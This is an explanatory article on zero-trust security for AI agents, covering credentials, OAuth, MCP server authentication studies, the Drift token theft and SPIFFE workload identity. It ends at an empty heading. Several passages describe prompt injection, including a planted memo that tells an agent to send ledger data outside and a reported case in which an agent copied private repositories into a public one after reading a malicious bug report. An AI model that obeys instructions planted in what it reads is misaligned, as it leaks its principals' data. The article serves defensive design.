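# Zero-trust architecture for AI agents: trust between machines without shared tokens or lasting sessions

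## Zero trust, agents, tokens and sessions

Zero trust is a computer security principle under which a system checks every request from a user, device or program, wherever the sender is on the network and even if it passed an earlier check. Companies adopted it during the 2010s to control employees' access to internal applications. Many requests to those applications now come from AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly consult a language model and act through tools, services or other agents until a task ends. An agent usually works on the authority of a principal, the person, organisation or program it makes requests for. It may also pass part of the work to a second agent that the principal doesn't know about. Engineers disagree about how that second agent should prove what it is and whose authority it carries.

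### Where zero trust came from

Perimeter security, the older arrangement, puts firewalls around a company's internal network and lets a machine inside reach most of what is there. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares it to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can move about freely. This arrangement worked well enough while employees worked in company buildings. Laptops, phones and cloud services then moved staff and applications outside the firewalls, and an intruder who got in at any point could go on from machine to machine.

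Criticism of perimeter security is older than the term "zero trust". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces this criticism to a US defence strategy called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers who campaigned for "de-perimeterization" from 2004. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the idea "zero trust" in 2010.

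Google built the best-known early implementation, BeyondCorp. The work began after Operation Aurora, a 2009 cyberattack, according to the project's own page, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google put its internal applications on the public internet behind a proxy and gave its office network almost no privileges, so working from headquarters gave employees almost no more access than working from a café. Ward and Beyer describe an engineer opening a code-review tool. Her laptop presents a certificate, which Google issues only to machines in its inventory. Because she has not yet signed in, the proxy sends her to a sign-on page, where she enters her password and a second factor and receives a short-lived token. An access control engine then checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust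 level. (A laptop that has missed a recent update might drop a level.) The engine repeats these checks on every request, but the token stands in for the sign-on until it expires, so the engineer does not have to sign in each time.

### The NIST tenets

NIST turned such practice into a general definition. Its aim is accurate decisions on each request, with the least privilege that the task needs, on a network that the designer assumes an attacker has already entered. Two words recur throughout: to authenticate is to establish who is asking, and to authorise is to decide whether they may have what they ask for. In plain words, the seven tenets of Rose and colleagues are these:

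1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, whatever network carries it.
3. Grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege that will do. Access to one resource does not bring access to another.
4. Decide by a policy that takes in current facts: the client's identity, the application, the state of the device, and perhaps behaviour, time or an attack in progress.
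5. Monitor the security of every device and program that the organisation owns or works with, and trust none of them inherently.
6. Authenticate and authorise before giving access, and keep re-evaluating while the access lasts.
7. Collect as much information as possible about assets, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

NIST's requirements are looser than the zero-trust slogan suggests. NIST defines zero trust in terms of decisions per request, but its third tenet refers to access per session, and the evaluation may have taken place only "sometime recently". Rose and colleagues warn against assuming that one login makes all later requests equally valid. But they leave the frequency of rechecking to each organisation's policy, which has to balance security against availability, usability and cost. Designers of agent systems can therefore disagree widely about sessions and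 all claim to follow NIST.

In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether a subject may use a resource, and a policy enforcement point in the path of the traffic allows or blocks the request. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision, for instance by issuing a credential for the session or telling the enforcement point to close a connection. Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers and staff who are past the security checkpoint move around the terminal and all count as trusted. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone and wants it to be as small as possible, which in practice means moving the checkpoint close to the resource.

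### A report for Alice

Alice works in a company's finance department and is allowed to read and change its ledgers. She asks agent A, a finance assistant, for a quarterly report. A passes the job to agent B, which specialises in reports, and B reads one ledger through a service, R. The enforcement point is R or a gateway in front of it. The request it receives comes from B, two steps away from Alice. R must determine which program is calling, on whose authority, and whether reading this ledger is part of the job. Several existing technologies each handle part of this.

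In public-key cryptography, a program holds two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it can give to anyone. To sign a message, the program computes a short digest of the message and applies the private key to it. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Nobody without the private key can feasibly make a new signature. A copied message still carries a valid signature, so protocols add a timestamp or a one-time number to stop an eavesdropper from resending it. The signature doesn't show who owns the key, so an authority that the parties already trust signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular name until a particular date. If B signs its request and attaches a certificate, R can verify both without any earlier contact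 with B.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that secures web connections. When a client connects, the server sends its certificate and signs the opening exchange with the matching private key. The two sides then derive temporary secret keys to encrypt everything that follows. Ordinary TLS identifies only the server. In mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and a signature, which would give R a verified name for the program connecting to it. This verification covers only one connection, so if a proxy between B and R ends one TLS connection and opens another, R sees the proxy's certificate instead of B's. Even without a proxy, R would get no information about Alice from B's certificate.

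OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving away a password. Suppose A wanted to read the ledger itself. A sends Alice to an authorization server, where she logs in and approves the access. The server then issues A an access token, which A attaches to each request to R. The token's scope lists what it permits, such as reading ledgers. Its audience names the service that should accept it, so the payroll system should reject a token meant for R. Access tokens typically last minutes or hours. A may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the authorization server to get new access tokens while Alice is away. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain named fields (issuer, subject, audience, expiry time and so on) followed by the issuer's signature. R can check that signature without calling the authorization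 server, so it may keep accepting a cancelled token until the expiry time passes.

Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The signature on a JWT shows who issued the token but not who is presenting it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, criticizes long-lived bearer tokens and API keys (fixed secret strings that programs send to a service) because anyone who obtains one can use it. The alternative is a bound credential ("sender-constrained" in the standards), which works only if the caller proves that it holds a particular private key.

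A session is state that a system keeps between requests and uses to accept or interpret later ones. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, keeps no such state, so when Alice logs in to a website, the site stores a record and gives her browser a random identifier, which the browser sends back with every request. The record lets Alice continue without retyping her password, and it keeps her place, for example in a half-finished form. Keeping her logged in is the sensitive part, since anyone who copies the identifier can act as Alice until the session ends. Doing without the server's record would not remove this risk entirely, because an access token that lasts an hour also leads R to accept a request at 10:50 based on a login at 10:00.

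### How agents connect, and how text can steer them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the harness (the software around the model) sends the call, and the result returns to the model as text. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, connects agents to one another. B publishes a card that lists its skills, and A sends it a task and collects the result without seeing how B does the work. In Alice's case, A could reach B over A2A, and B could reach R over MCP. Neither protocol settles who may do what. Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, that MCP supplies an OAuth boundary for servers on the web but no policy for individual tools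 or inputs. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), A2A helps agents find each other and protects integrity with signatures, but leaves decisions on identity and authorisation to other protocols. MCP once had its own sessions, but its maintainers have removed them.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the data from a tool in one stream and has no dependable way of telling them apart. An attacker who can write to something the agent will read, such as an email or an invoice, can plant an instruction there. Silverlock describes a case close to Alice's, in which an agent reconciling two ledgers finds a memo with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case at an outside payment processor. An agent that obeys is a hijacked agent, which an attacker steers through what it reads while its keys, certificates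 and tokens remain genuine. R could verify every signature without detecting the attack, because B really did sign the request.

### Why agents strain the model

Zero trust can apply to software as well as people. Rose and colleagues count applications and "other non-human entities" among the subjects that request access. But the practice developed around employees with laptops. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026), who write from Google, now call the assumptions of their company's BeyondCorp model insufficient: that users are human, that they act at human speed, and that the application is the right boundary for trust.

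BeyondCorp's inventory tracks a laptop for as long as it is in use. A run of agent B may finish in minutes, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Teams often give such agents the kind of long-lived key that suits a payroll system or a nightly batch job. Silverlock objects that the key remains valid after the work ends and stays in memory or a log file, where someone else can take it.

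The speed of agents causes problems for both automated controls and human approval. Valente and Zalewski report that Google's older infrastructure strains under tens of millions of concurrent machine-driven actions per second. Alarms tuned to human behaviour may also react too late. In Silverlock's example, an agent with a database connection and an open route to the internet can read a table and send it away before the monitoring has finished sampling. Asking a person to approve each step does not scale either. Both Silverlock and NIST expect people who face a stream of prompts to start clicking "allow" without reading them.

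BeyondCorp could judge an employee's next request largely by device health and the user's verified identity, but these are much weaker evidence of what an agent will do after reading a stranger's text. Otsuka and colleagues note that even without an attacker, a model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee its behaviour.

Alice is also separated from R by a delegation chain, the sequence of principals and agents through which authority reaches the one that acts, here B. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but lacks a way to link several. Alice's name and the limits she intended can be lost between A and B.

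Opinions differ on how much new machinery all this requires. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that designers must build identity for agents from first principles. NIST takes nearly the opposite position in its August post, attributing most of the failures to decades-old bad habits and treating the existing standards as the foundation to build on. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, had already proposed a NIST project to demonstrate those standards on agents. For Alice's report, NIST's position looks sound for recognising B, which certificates and bound tokens can already do. The case for something new is stronger at the handover from A to B. Neither existing nor new credentials control what B does after reading the planted memo.

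### Four ways for B to reach the ledger

B cannot read the ledger until R accepts some credential from it. The company has four options.

1. **Alice's own login.** B receives her password, takes over her open session, or runs on her computer under her account. R sees Alice. B can now change ledgers as well as read them, because Alice can, and the log records her as the one who did it. Valente and Zalewski use the term "ambient authority" for this wholesale transfer of a user's permissions, which are often too broad to begin with.

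2. **A shared key.** The company gives one API key to all its reporting programs. R sees the key, and cannot tell B from A or from a thief. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

3. **A token handed on by A.** Alice approves an access token for A, and A forwards it to B. The token can be much narrower than her login, limited to reading ledgers for the next ten minutes. But R sees a token that belongs to A, with no sign that B is using it, and B can keep a copy and use it for anything within its scope until it expires. If the token is bound to A's private key, forwarding it does not work at all unless A gives B the key too or signs on B's behalf.

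4. **A credential of its own.** B authenticates as B. R can write B's name in the log, restrict B to reading, and cut B off without disturbing Alice or A. NIST recommends this course, with each agent's credentials and permissions tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The tie is the difficult part. If R looks only at B's name, anyone who can get B to produce a report can learn what is in the ledger, including people who could never open it themselves. B's credential has to come with evidence that Alice asked A for this report and that A passed the job to B.

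## What goes wrong when agents share tokens or borrow a user's login

Suppose agent A writes its requests to a log file for debugging, and each entry includes the access token that lets A read the ledgers for Alice. A contractor who can open the log copies the token and sends it to R from a laptop at home. Because it is a bearer token, R accepts it and returns the ledgers.

A shorter lifetime limits the damage, since a token that lasts ten minutes gives the contractor only ten minutes of access. The same goes for a stolen session identifier. But many agents use API keys that never expire. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, explains that some of the services behind the tools don't support OAuth, so many MCP servers ask the user for an API key instead. The server usually reads the key from a command-line argument or an environment variable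 (a setting that a program receives when it starts), and the value often comes from a configuration file. Trail of Bits saw this pattern in the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. A configuration file is ordinary text, and other programs running under the same account can usually read it.

An attack in November 2025 gives some idea of how many credentials a machine can hold. The Shai-Hulud 2 malware came inside packages on npm, a public repository of JavaScript code, and collected passwords, keys and tokens from the machines that installed them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analyses the data stolen from 6,943 machines. The stolen data contained 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on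 the same machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, so the numbers don't describe a typical laptop.

Leaked keys also tend to keep working. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% were still valid. Replacing a key can break every build script and software image that contains a copy, so many teams don't replace it.

### One key for many callers

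If all the reporting programs share one API key, R's log does not show which one read the payroll ledger at three in the morning. The security team can compare network addresses and times, but agents in the same cloud may share an address. Revoking the key blocks every program that uses it, not just the one that read the ledger.

An MCP server can cause the same confusion even if each agent has its own identity. The server is a separate program with its own credentials for the service behind it, and that service receives only the server's identity. Suppose B reads the ledger through such a server, and Alice approves the connection in the morning. If a script from the marketing department calls the same server that afternoon, the server reuses Alice's approval and fetches the ledger for the script too, even though nobody has stolen anything.

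In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion. They built a tool to look for it in 6,137 MCP servers. The tool finds where an incoming call turns into an action, follows the code from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and looks for a permission check on the way. For servers that store approvals, it also makes calls to check whether they succeed under an existing approval. In 2,846 servers (46.4%), the authorisation check was missing, or the server stored an approval and reused it for later calls.

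That percentage combines servers that never check with servers that check once and remember the answer. Remembering does little harm on a laptop where one agent is the only caller, but Huang and colleagues point out that several agents and scripts often use the same server. The 46.4% is best read as the share of servers that would fail to keep callers apart if more than one connected. In a smaller test that comes closer to measuring immediate danger, the same team found that eight of 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

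### An agent with all of Alice's rights

If B runs under Alice's account, it could misread an instruction and alter a ledger, although the report only requires reading one. The arrangement is popular anyway because nobody has to work out beforehand which ledgers a report needs, and B never stops halfway for lack of permission.

Coding agents commonly act with the developer's own credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how they pick up whatever credentials are already in the developer's environment, which may include a key for logging in to servers, a GitHub token, a cloud account profile and a token for publishing packages. The services that accept these credentials cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

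In 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs reported a case of this kind, which Ganesan analyses. An agent read a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository, followed its instructions, and copied the contents of private repositories into a public one. According to Ganesan, the root cause was that the agent's single token covered every repository its user could reach. A token for the public repository alone would not have stopped the agent from following the instructions, but the agent would have had nothing private to publish.

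### A token for the wrong service

Suppose R sits behind an MCP server called M, and B sends M a token with each request. M should accept the token only if its audience field names M. If M skips this check, it will also accept a token that Alice approved for another service, such as the company calendar. Anyone who runs or has broken into the calendar service can then use the tokens it receives to access the ledgers.

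Token passthrough is a related mistake, in which M forwards B's token unchanged to R. The token's audience is M, so R can accept it only by ignoring the audience field. B can then send the same token directly to R, bypassing any limits M enforces. Requests that came through M also appear in R's log as if they came directly from B.

To address the audience problem, the July 2026 version of the protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires a client to name the server it wants to reach when it requests a token, and requires a server to verify that each token was meant for it. Naming the server helps only if the authorization server supports the feature. To call R properly, M needs a separate token with R as its audience.

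### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has been induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. B becomes one if it reads the ledger with its own credential and passes the figures to Bob in sales, who cannot open the ledger himself.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns developers about a subtler version of this problem, which occurs during login when an MCP server acts as a proxy for another company's service. The proxy registers with that service once, under a single name, while any number of client programs register with the proxy automatically. When Alice first approves the proxy, the outside service leaves a cookie in her browser so that she won't have to approve it again. Later, an attacker registers a program with the proxy and gets Alice to open a login link. The outside service recognises the proxy's name and the cookie, skips the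 approval page, and completes the login for the attacker's program, which Alice was never asked to approve.

The July 2026 specification deprecates automatic registration, though the guidance notes that the attack still applies to some proxies.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes token theft, the confused deputy and excessive permissions. It lists a threat only if there is evidence that someone has carried it out, in a laboratory or in the field.

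### What live servers ask of their callers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest scan of live servers for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026). They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 addresses that might belong to MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

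Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication, 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random sample of the open servers and judged most to be tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had left open by mistake. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The scan missed servers behind firewalls and on private networks, where a company would probably put Alice's ledgers.

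The protocol's history explains some of the unevenness. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first specification, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. OAuth became the prescribed method in March 2025, and the audience check followed in June. A developer who built a server in the first months and never updated it could have followed the rules at the time.

### Flaws in the OAuth logins

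Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the OAuth servers carried out a login. After Alice approves, the authorization server normally sends a one-time code, rather than the access token, through her browser to a return address that the client program has registered. The client then exchanges the code for a token. A thief who gets the code can try to exchange it first, which PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) is meant to prevent. The client generates a random secret and sends only a digest of it with the initial request. It must then produce the secret to collect the token, so a stolen code is useless on its own.

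The team ran complete logins on 119 servers, using their own accounts, and tried small alterations to each step. They confirmed 325 flaws and found at least one on every server:

- On 114 servers, an anonymous program could register any return address it liked, including one that an attacker controls.
- On 81, the authorization server accepted a login without PKCE or with a weakened form of it.
- On 72, the approval page did not show the return address, so a user could not see where the code would go.
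- On 28, the server failed to hold a login to the return address that the client had registered.

Most of these flaws cause no harm on their own. In the attacks that Zhou and colleagues describe, the victim also has to open a prepared link and complete the login. But some combinations are serious. If a server accepts an attacker's return address and does not require PKCE, one approval from Alice gives the attacker a working token for her account. Zhou and colleagues did not take over any real user's account. Their project led to nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

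The 119 servers are a small and unusual subset of the 2,428 that use OAuth. The team began with the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, because testing each of the others would have required manual work. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed during testing, and 316 servers that restricted access to particular companies and were presumably among the better protected. The finding that 96.6% have registration flaws therefore applies to publicly testable servers with automatic registration, and the figure for all OAuth servers could be much lower. Flaws are also common in ordinary OAuth logins, and Zhou and colleagues cite an older test in which 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

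### A higher figure from a different test

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a result that looks much worse, with 380 of the 414 live servers it audited (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered possible addresses in July 2026 from eleven sources, including code repositories, package registries and directories of MCP servers.

Much of the gap between Padilla's results and those of Zhou and colleagues comes from how Padilla chose servers. His scanner sent each address an opening message without credentials and tested only the servers that accepted it. A server that requires OAuth is supposed to reply with an authentication error, so the scan excluded many protected servers before the count began. A server without OAuth may still demand an API key or a static token, though Padilla found that some of the tokens were empty or easy to guess.

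His scan of 21 July allows a closer comparison with the May study. It found that 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, let anyone use their tools without a credential. The May figure was higher, at 40.55%, even though Padilla's selection favoured open servers. Padilla counted servers whose tools worked without a credential, while Zhou and colleagues classified servers mainly from the opening exchange, so some they counted as open may ask for a credential later. The two studies also drew on different directories. Any such figure dates quickly, because 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared three days later.

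### Credentials on the far side of the server

The most widely quoted statistic about MCP credentials is that 53% of servers use static keys and only 8.5% use OAuth. It comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a project of the security company Astrix. Skverer's team downloaded the README files from 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials mentioned there. The team did not contact any servers, though Ganesan, for one, cites the statistic as a result about 5,205 servers.

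About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the sample was smaller than is usually cited. The model could not determine the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Skverer acknowledges both problems, and also that the model was probably unreliable on the simpler question of whether a server needs credentials at all (it classified 88% as needing them). The sample was also skewed towards popular repositories.

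Skverer also studied a different credential from the one in the scans. Zhou and colleagues and Padilla measured what a caller must present to the MCP server (the step from B to M in Alice's case), while Skverer's README study measured what the MCP server presents to the service behind it (the step from M to R). The same server can therefore count as good in one study and bad in the other, for instance if it makes callers log in with OAuth but uses a single permanent key for the database.

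The count of leaked secrets also mostly concerns this outgoing side. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian's summary of its annual report, counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub during 2025. GitGuardian verified that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when detected. In the company's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, the most common types among these are Google API keys (19.2%) and PostgreSQL connection strings (14%), which typically include the database password. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides that tell users to put the key straight into the configuration file.

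This figure counts secrets, not servers, so it doesn't give a rate. It is also small next to the 28.65 million new secrets of all kinds that GitGuardian found in public GitHub code in the same year. But it is evidence that the practice Trail of Bits described has put working keys in public view.

| Study | What it examined | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | What a caller must present | 40.55% nothing, 29.00% static token or key, 30.45% OAuth |
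| Padilla | 414 live servers that answered without credentials | Whether callers log in through OAuth | 91.8% do not |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | Whether permission is tied to the caller | 46.4% with missing, stored or reused authorisation |
| Skverer | README files from 5,205 repositories | What the server presents to the service behind it | 53% static, 8.5% OAuth, 26.4% unknown |
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub | Leaked secrets | 24,008, of which 2,117 worked |

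All five studies measure exposure, but none estimates how often attackers exploit it. Incident reports can't supply that number either, because a theft becomes public only if someone notices it, investigates and publishes. Ganesan says he chose his five incidents because they had public analyses and illustrated different mechanisms. Nobody knows how many agents hold tokens or how many thefts go unnoticed, so the known cases can't be used to calculate a rate. They still show how a failure unfolds and how far it can spread.

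### The Drift theft

The best-documented theft began at Salesloft, which sells Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Customers could connect Drift to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift then held each customer's OAuth tokens for those systems.

Salesloft said intruders had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into the Amazon cloud environment where Drift ran and took customers' tokens, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Salesloft did not explain how they got into either one.

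*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the rest of the incident, based on Google's investigation. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers. They searched this data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse. The intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens.

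Google's analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the breach. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Some of the 700 may have lost no data, and others may have lost data without announcing it.

Drift's case mainly illustrates the reuse of stolen bearer tokens. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce, which accepted the tokens because they were valid. Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new access tokens. The logs were of limited help too, because the real chatbot and the thieves appeared under the same account, the Drift connection user. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to review that account's activity. To help tell the two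 apart, they published the network addresses and client software names that the thieves had used. The chatbot's language model plays no part in any of these reports of the attack.

When many organisations' tokens are stored in one place, a single breach can affect all of them. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. GitGuardian's researchers found a similar risk at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. A flaw in Smithery's build process exposed a token with far more rights than it needed. The token would have let an attacker run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and read the API keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian disclosed the flaw itself and doesn't report any theft.

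Cleaning up after the Drift breach was harder than cancelling the tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Google issued its warning six days later. Until then, customers had little reason to replace the passwords and cloud keys in their exported records. Those credentials kept working after the Drift tokens had stopped. Salesloft could replace the OAuth credentials it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel each key themselves at the service that had issued it.

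Bound tokens might have been useless to the intruders, who would also have needed Drift's private key. Binding the tokens would have helped much less if Drift had kept that key in the same cloud environment, where the intruders might have copied it or used it there.

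## The first view: a short-lived identity for every agent

An agent that stores no long-lived key gives a thief less to steal, but it still needs to prove to a service what it is. Cloud infrastructure can already recognise a program when it starts and issue it an identity that expires within minutes or hours.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating AI agents the same way. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud division, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and several of these companies sell identity products. By September 2026, an IETF working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own. The adopted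 text is a starting point, and the group can still change any part of it.

### Why treat an agent as a workload

A workload is a piece of software that runs for a particular purpose. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) gives containers, virtual machines and short-lived cloud functions as examples. Kasselman and colleagues count AI agents as workloads too. This is reasonable from the ledger service's side, because when agent B connects to R, R receives a request for data from a program and can check B's certificate just as it would check a payroll system's.

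In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo argues that the industry has most of the standards it needs but hasn't put them together. He says new proposals for agent identity kept inventing token formats and credential lifecycles that already existed, so he and his co-authors chose to define no new protocol and to name a gap wherever the existing ones fell short. One gap is approval by a person in the middle of a task. The existing approval protocol expects the client to ask for it, but here the service would have to. Lombardo also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs log in with workload credentials instead of static API keys. This is good evidence that the method works for a program calling one company's platform. Alice's report is harder because B is acting for someone else.

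Lombardo accepts that agents differ from other workloads. They choose their tools while running, a single task may cross several organisations, and many instances last only seconds or minutes. This rapid turnover is a reason to issue identities automatically, because nobody can hand out passwords that quickly. Identity can't solve the problem of agents freely choosing their tools.

Using established standards also doesn't guarantee a safe result. The 119 MCP servers on which Zhou and colleagues found login flaws all used OAuth. Brian Campbell, who co-wrote the draft, warned at a working group meeting in June that OAuth looks simple but has many security edge cases, according to the minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

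### From identifier to compliance

Kasselman and colleagues arrange the standards in a stack they call an Agent Identity Management System. Each of the first six layers below depends on the ones before it, while policy and compliance apply to all of them.

| Layer | What it provides for agent B |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique name within the company's trust domain, the set of systems that accept identities from the same issuer |
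| Credentials | Cryptographic evidence that B controls that name |
| Provisioning | Checks on B and its surroundings, followed by automatic issuance and renewal |
| Authentication | A way for B to prove its identity to R, by mutual TLS or by signing messages |
| Authorisation | An OAuth access token that names B as the client and Alice as the person it acts for |
| Monitoring and remediation | Logs of what B did for whom, and signals that make services withdraw access |
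| Policy | The settings and rules for all the layers above |
| Compliance | Audits of the recorded behaviour against those rules |

The draft requires every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which looks like a web address and stays the same for the life of the workload identity. B's might be spiffe://company.example/finance/reports. The identifier isn't secret, and anyone can put it in a request, so R ignores it unless a credential comes with it. Every credential must have an expiry time. The draft recommends a short lifetime but doesn't require one or specify a number of minutes.

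Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" because they can be stolen, last a long time and are hard to replace. The objection appears in a note and is not a formal prohibition. For older systems that don't accept the new credentials, the draft lets an agent exchange its main credential for one the system accepts, provided there is a service that can make the exchange. If the system accepts only an API key, the key still has to be stored, though a gateway can store it for B.

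The language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to those its tools need. If a token is in the text the model reads, an attacker may be able to plant an instruction that gets the model to repeat the token in an email or web request. The harness should therefore add the credential after the model has chosen a tool and written the inputs.

Keeping credentials out of the prompt is not enough when an agent has a terminal. A coding agent may run a command that prints environment variables or opens a configuration file, and the harness sends the output, including any credentials, back to the model. Agyn, a platform for running AI agents, deals with this by keeping secrets outside the agent's container. Each agent also receives a certificate when it starts. A hijacked agent can't find the secrets by searching its container, but it can still request anything that the certificate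 and the platform's rules allow.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

Even when credentials are issued automatically, B has to prove what it is before it can get its first one, and the usual proof would be another credential. Someone would then have to store that secret on the machine, with the same risks as an API key.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE avoids the first secret by relying on parties that can already observe the program. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server, which signs credentials, and a helper program on every machine. The helper's name in SPIRE is "agent", but it is not an AI agent.

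An administrator first creates a registration entry that links B's identifier to properties that B must have. The entry might require a particular service account in Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and a machine in the finance group. If B runs on a rented Amazon machine, issuance then goes as follows:

1. **Node check.** The helper starts and gets a document from Amazon that identifies the machine. It sends this to the SPIRE server, which asks Amazon whether the document is valid. The server may also look up further properties, such as the machine's group. It then issues the helper a certificate of its own.

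2. **Preparation.** The helper fetches the registration entries for programs that may run on this machine. It requests a certificate for each one, and the server signs them. The helper keeps the certificates in memory, so B's is usually ready before B asks.

3. **Workload check.** B starts and contacts the helper through a local connection, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling. It then looks up that process's properties, such as its user account, file path or Kubernetes service account.

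4. **Delivery.** The helper compares these properties with the registration entries. If they match B's entry, it gives B the certificate and the matching private key.

5. **Renewal.** The helper gets a replacement before the certificate expires and passes it to B. Nobody has to approve the renewal or edit a file.

The resulting credential is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID). It comes in several forms, which differ in what a thief can do with a copy.

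The X.509-SVID is the kind of certificate used in TLS, and it contains B's identifier and public key. B must sign with its private key when it connects to R, so the certificate is a bound credential.

The JWT-SVID is a signed token that B attaches to a request. Kasselman and colleagues classify it as a short-lived bearer credential. Companies use it anyway because a token in the request passes through proxies that would hide B's certificate from R. An agent with an automatically issued identity can therefore still be exposed to the theft described for Alice's access token.

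The WIMSE group is working on a token without this weakness. Its Workload Identity Token also contains a public key, and the caller must prove that it holds the matching private key. Slides from the IETF's July 2026 meeting listed the token's specification as in last call, the final review within the group. SPIRE can issue such tokens, but SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* still labels the option experimental.

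A short-lived identity doesn't guarantee short-lived access, either. If B uses a five-minute identity to obtain an access token that lasts an hour, R may keep accepting the token for most of an hour after the identity expires, so the company has to shorten the token's lifetime as well.

### What the company still has to trust

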